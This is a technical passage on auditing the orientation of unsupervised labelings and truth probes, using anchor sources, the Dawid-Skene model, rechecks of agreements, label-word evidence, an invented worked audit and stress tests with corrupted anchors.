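A second source doesn't remove the ambiguity, but it shows how reliable the labeling and each source are. Suppose sources A and B label the same random items, the classes are equally common, and the errors of A, B and the labeling are independent. For each pair, we compute twice the agreement rate minus one:

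| Pair | Agreement rate | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling and A | 74% | 0.48 |
| Labeling and B | 68% | 0.36 |
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |

Each number in the last column is the product of two reliabilities, where reliability is 2a − 1 for the labeling and 1 − 2e for an anchor source. Multiplying the two numbers that involve the labeling and dividing by the third cancels the reliabilities of A and B:

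(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.36, so a = 0.8

(1 − 2e_A)² = 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.64, so e_A = 0.1

(1 − 2e_B)² = 0.36 × 0.48 / 0.48 = 0.36, so e_B = 0.2

Each square root could also be negative. The inverted solution, a = 0.2, e_A = 0.9 and e_B = 0.8, fits the three agreement rates equally well.

*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) uses this calculation to estimate the reliability of crowd workers, and chooses the sign by assuming that the workers' average reliability is positive. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) instead assumes that more than half of the sources are better than chance.

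The choice matters here because an unsupervised labeling has an arbitrary sign. Suppose the labeling is 95 percent accurate but inverted, so its reliability is −0.9, while A and B are each wrong 35 percent of the time, so theirs is 0.3. The average is negative, so under the averaging rule we would trust the inverted labeling and reject both anchor sources. Counting sources gives the right answer because two of the three are better than chance. Applying the assumption only to the anchors is safer still.

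The estimates need many items. In this example, the standard error of a is about 4 percentage points with 200 items and about 12 with 20. Bonald and Combes prove that the number of items needed to estimate one source's reliability grows as the inverse fourth power of the reliability of the best other pair, so halving that pair's reliability multiplies the number of items needed by about 16.

Shared errors can make the result wrong in a way that can't be detected from the three numbers. The same numbers would also fit a labeling with a = 0.9 and sources with e_A = 0.2 and e_B = 0.275, if A and B were both wrong on 10.75 percent of items instead of the 5.5 percent expected from independent errors. In that case the calculation would overestimate the anchors' accuracy and underestimate the labeling's.

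### Dawid and Skene's model

The standard model for this kind of estimate comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. It gives each labeler a table with the probability of every answer for every true class, so it allows more than two classes and lets a labeler miss true statements more often than false ones. The EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm fits the model in two alternating steps:

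1. Use the current error rates to compute how probable each true label is for each item.
2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates and the share of items in each class.

Swapping the class names throughout the model doesn't change how well it fits the data, so fit can't be used to choose between the two versions. The assumption that labelers are on average better than chance usually enters through the algorithm's starting point. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, start from the majority opinion, which leads the algorithm toward the version in which most labelers are right. If most labelers share a misconception, the algorithm will tend to settle on the inverted version and give the well-informed minority high error rates.

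In Walter and Irwig's example, three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for a thickened lung lining. The model estimates that the readers missed 24, 36 and 25 percent of the true cases. Comparing each reader with the majority of the three gives only 15, 25 and 16 percent, because the majority misses cases too. Reader 2 looks the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig note that the results are also consistent with readers 1 and 3 making correlated errors.

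Three readers cannot settle that question. The model has seven unknowns, namely two error rates per reader and the share of true cases, and the data supply exactly seven independent numbers. A fourth reader brings the totals to nine unknowns and 15 numbers, which leaves six to test whether the model fits. For the simpler calculation above, the test with four sources is whether

c₁₂ × c₃₄ = c₁₃ × c₂₄ = c₁₄ × c₂₃

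where c is twice the agreement rate of a pair minus one. A clear violation suggests that some sources share errors. Passing the test is weaker evidence. If all four sources follow common belief, apart from independent slips, they pass it perfectly, and the model estimates how well each one tracks common belief instead of the truth.

*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) shows that its model for C classes needs at least 2C − 1 labels per item, which is three for two classes and 19 for ten. Even with that many labels, the data determine the classes only up to a renaming.

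*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid and Skene's model when several language models label the same items and have different biases. But Dawid and Skene's model assumes that labelers err independently given the true label, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies as its key assumption. This assumption fails for language models that learned the same misconceptions.

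*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* also describes an extension called GLAD, which adds a difficulty value β for each item. A labeler with ability α is right with probability 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)). An item that capable labelers usually get wrong needs a negative β, but reversing both the item's true label and the sign of β gives the same probabilities for the observed labels. If β can be negative, each item therefore has the same ambiguity as the whole labeling.

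### The audit in order

Agreement rates alone aren't enough, so an audit also has to examine individual labels. The order of the audit's steps matters, because seeing the results early makes it tempting to adjust the labeling or the rules.

1. **Fix the labeling.** Save the labels and identify the blocks before looking at the audit anchors. Anchors that already served as seeds or training data can't be used here, because the labeling may have adapted to them.
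2. **Draw the anchors.** Pick items at random within each block, use at least two sources, and record who supplied each label. Set the margin below which you will abstain.
3. **Vote.** Count agreements and disagreements for each block as well as overall.
4. **Map the disagreements.** Tabulate them by subject and source.
5. **Recheck.** Verify the disagreements together with a random sample of the agreements, without telling the checkers which are which.
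6. **Drop each source in turn.** Repeat the vote without it. If the result changes, the orientation depends on that source.
7. **Abstain where the margin is too small.** Leave those blocks unoriented until better anchors are available.

The stopping rule for independent errors gives a minimum for the abstention margin, and a certificate against r changed labels requires a margin above 2r. With 11 anchors and q = 0.82, a plain vote picks the wrong orientation 0.7 percent of the time. Abstaining when the margin is below 5 reduces this to about 0.01 percent but gives no orientation in 12 percent of cases.

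### Why agreements need rechecking too

Rechecking only the items where the anchors and the labeling disagree would miss any errors they share. It seems efficient because at least one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree.

The FDA illustrates this with 220 people who take a new test and an established but imperfect one. The tests agree on 211 people, or 95.9 percent. The other nine take an accurate third test, which matches the new test for eight of them. If we use the third test to correct the established test's results, agreement rises to 219 of 220, or 99.5 percent. But both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 people they agreed on, so the new test's real accuracy is 212 of 220, or 96.4 percent.

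This kind of correction can only increase agreement. The FDA points out that even replacing the third test with a coin toss would increase it. In the earlier example, 6 of 20 anchors agreed with the labeling. If we "recheck" the 14 disagreements by tossing a coin, about seven will change to match the labeling, raising agreement to about 13 of 20. This reverses the vote, although we have learned nothing. If we had tossed a coin for all 20, about ten would have agreed, and we would have seen that the check was worthless.

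For an unbiased estimate of a new test's accuracy, the FDA therefore requires an accurate check that covers at least a sample of the agreements. We must then scale up the errors found in that sample. If we check one agreement in four, each shared error we find represents about four.

Asking the same labelers again is of little use because they may repeat their mistake. If no independent check exists, the surprisingly popular rule may help, provided that some labelers know the correct labels.

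### Reading the pattern of disagreement

The map of disagreements shows where to look, but each pattern has more than one explanation.

| Pattern | First suspicion | Rival explanations | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered across subjects and sources | Independent slips in the anchors or the labeling | Many small misconceptions | Recheck and look for a common cause |
| Concentrated in one subject, for all sources | Labelers share a misconception | The labeling is inverted there or follows another concept | Get verified anchors in that subject |
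| Concentrated in one source, for all subjects | The source is careless, hostile or misread the instructions | It is right, and the others share the labeling's mistakes | Verify items that several sources labeled |
| About half of all anchors disagree | The labeling or the anchors are no better than guessing | Oppositely oriented blocks cancel out, one class is rare, or the labeling follows another concept | Count agreement separately by block and class |

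A source that disagrees with nearly everything may have swapped "true" and "false". Reversing its labels makes them useful again, but only if other evidence has already settled the orientation.

Chance alone produces some apparent patterns. With 30 anchors per subject and q = 0.82, a given subject has ten or more disagreements about 3 percent of the time. With 20 subjects, at least one reaches ten in nearly half of audits.

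The mix of classes can also make the rate of disagreement differ between subjects. In the FDA's example, the two tests agree on 98.2 percent of healthy people but only 88.2 percent of people with the condition. A subject with more true statements could show more disagreement even if everybody is just as reliable there.

### Orientation from the meaning of the label words

Some evidence about orientation doesn't come from anchors. ICM draws on the model's knowledge of the words "True" and "False", and a probe can use label words too.

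Scoville, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*, do this with a probe related to CCS. They replace vague labels such as "yes" with descriptions such as "right to audit". They feed the two descriptions to the model without an item attached, and briefly train the probe to output 0 on one description's activations and 1 on the other's. The unsupervised training starts from this probe, so it should end in the orientation that matches the descriptions.

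They compare this with using the true answers to choose the orientation afterward. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive items a method finds with the share of its positive labels that are right.

| Base model | Reviews: answers, words | Contracts: answers, words | Legal issues: answers, words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95.7, 95.5 | 93.1, 93.4 | 88.1, 87.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 95.4, 95.2 | 91.3, 81.7 | 80.5, 78.7 |
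| Llama 3 8B | 95.5, 95.5 | 79.8, 75.9 | 78.3, 51.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 95.4, 95.4 | 88.9, 63.4 | 69.7, 77.9 |

The words worked almost perfectly on product and movie reviews, where "positive" and "negative" have an obvious meaning. On legal texts, the result depended on the model. The fall from 78.3 to 51.2 is about what we would expect if roughly half of the 16 legal-issue tasks were inverted and each inverted task scored about 22 instead of 78. Scoville and colleagues say the method "can occasionally fail" to give the preferred orientation, and that they don't understand why the Mistral models did better.

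Inversion can't explain every difference, because one score rose from 69.7 to 77.9. Either the initial training also affected how well the probes separated the classes, or the runs varied by chance. The legal tasks did have anchors, because their prompts contained six labeled examples, which Scoville and colleagues also used in the initial training. The failures therefore occurred despite some correct labels.

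More recent work doesn't always attempt this step. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) finds a direction from pairs of statements that differ in truth value, without using labels for which statement in each pair is true. It still relies on labels to choose the direction's sign.

The words are most useful as a cross-check. If they have given the right orientation in 90 percent of similar tasks, they contribute odds of 9 to 1, equivalent to about one and a half net agreeing anchors at q = 0.82. A conflict between the words and a large vote margin is a reason to recheck the anchors, because the words don't depend on the labelers. However, since the words come from the model, they may reflect its errors about the task.

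A known class share can also help check the orientation. If 20 percent of the statements are true and the labeling is 90 percent accurate on both classes, the true group should contain 26 percent of the items and the false group 74 percent, so the smaller group is the true one. This check fails when the classes are balanced, or when the labeling splits the items evenly even though one class is rare.

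### One audit worked through

In an invented example, a labeling covers 2,000 statements, 500 in each of four subjects. The method is supposed to orient all four subjects the same way, but the auditor isn't sure it does, so she holds a separate vote for each. Sources A, B and C each label ten random statements per subject. The auditor will abstain on any subject where the margin is below 8, or would be below 4 if any one source were dropped.

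The table shows how many of each source's ten anchors agree with the current orientation.

| Subject | A | B | C | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 9 | 8 | 9 | 26 to 4 |
| History | 8 | 9 | 8 | 25 to 5 |
| Physics | 9 | 8 | 9 | 26 to 4 |
| Medicine | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 to 18 |

Overall, 89 of 120 anchors agree. Geography, history and physics keep a margin of at least 12 whichever source the auditor drops. In medicine, a separate vote would reverse the labels, but its margin of 6 is too small. Dropping source A or B produces a tie, and dropping C gives 16 to 4 in favor of reversal. The auditor therefore abstains on medicine for now.

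The results on the medical anchors may arise because A and B share a misconception, or because the labeling is inverted in medicine and C shares its errors. To find out which, the auditor verifies all 31 disagreements, the 12 agreements in medicine, and 22 of the 77 agreements elsewhere, for a total of 65 checks.

In medicine, A and B account for 16 of the 18 disagreements. The anchor is wrong in 15 of those 16, and the labeling is wrong in the other. The labeling is also wrong in both of C's disagreements. In one of the 12 agreements, A's anchor and the labeling are both wrong. In total, A and B got 16 of their 20 medical labels wrong, and C got all ten right. The labeling is right on 26 of the 30 items, so the verified vote is 26 to 4 in favor of the current orientation. The auditor therefore keeps it and discards the medical anchors from A and B.

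In the other subjects, the labeling is wrong in seven of the 13 disagreements. One of the 22 rechecked agreements is a shared error, which scales up to 3.5 among all 77 agreements. The estimated accuracy is therefore (90 − 7 − 3.5)/90, or 88 percent. Counting only the errors among the disagreements would have given 92 percent. The estimate is rough because finding one error in 22 is compatible with an error rate as high as 23 percent, which would lower the accuracy to about 73 percent. Rechecking more agreements would narrow this range.

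Following the separate vote in medicine would have lowered accuracy there from about 87 to 13 percent and overall accuracy from about 88 to 70 percent. If the recheck had supported A and B instead, reversing the labels in medicine would have been correct.

### Stress-testing the whole procedure

An audit examines one labeling, whereas a stress test measures how often a procedure fails when the anchors are bad. A stress test requires data with known answers, which the tester hides from the procedure and uses only for scoring. The tester corrupts the anchors and runs the whole procedure from the beginning, including any search, training, vote and abstention rule.

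The test should include three kinds of error, at rates such as 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent:

- For random errors, reverse labels chosen by chance.
- For rule-based errors, reverse every label to which a rule applies, such as those in one subject or those that contradict a common belief.
- For worst-case errors, reverse the labels that do the most damage.

For a vote, the worst case is easy to find, because the attacker reverses anchors that agree with the correct orientation. For a search, trying every combination usually takes too much computation, since even three wrong labels among 20 anchors can be chosen in 1,140 ways. A tester can reverse each label alone and then combine the most harmful changes, but this may miss the worst case.

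Each setting needs many runs with fresh anchors and new random starts. If 300 runs produce no inversion, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the inversion rate is below 1 percent. The tester should report the share of runs that were inverted or redirected as well as the average signed accuracy, because a few inverted runs among many good ones may not be noticeable in the average.

Detecting redirection requires data labeled for a rival concept as well as for the truth, such as LIAR with its labels for political stance. The tester scores each run separately on the items where the two sets of labels agree and on the contested items:

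| Outcome | Accuracy where truth and rival agree | Accuracy on contested items |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | High |
| Inverted | Low | Low |
| Redirected | High | Low |
| Redirected and inverted | Low | High |
| No better than guessing | About 50% | About 50% |

The data should also resemble the intended use. Canavan and colleagues trained methods to separate malicious computer commands from harmless ones, using training sets in which 99 or 100 percent of the examples were harmless. Only a probe trained on an easy labeled dataset exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. When the researchers mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the math. An anchor on such an opinion has no correct label, so a test should include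 some such items and record whether the procedure abstains on them.

Canavan and colleagues used the true answers to set each unsupervised probe's direction. A full stress test would also have to set the direction using the corrupted anchors.

We can calculate the risk of inversion directly for a simple vote. The table gives this risk for a labeling with a = 0.9 and 21 anchors.

| Wrong anchors | Chosen at random | Chosen to do the most damage |
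|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 7.2% | 35% |

Rule-based errors that don't make a single overall vote riskier can still do serious damage when each subject gets its own vote. If the six wrong labels all fall among the seven anchors for one subject, the overall vote still has a 0.8 percent risk of inverting the labeling, but a separate vote on that subject inverts its labels about 99 percent of the time.
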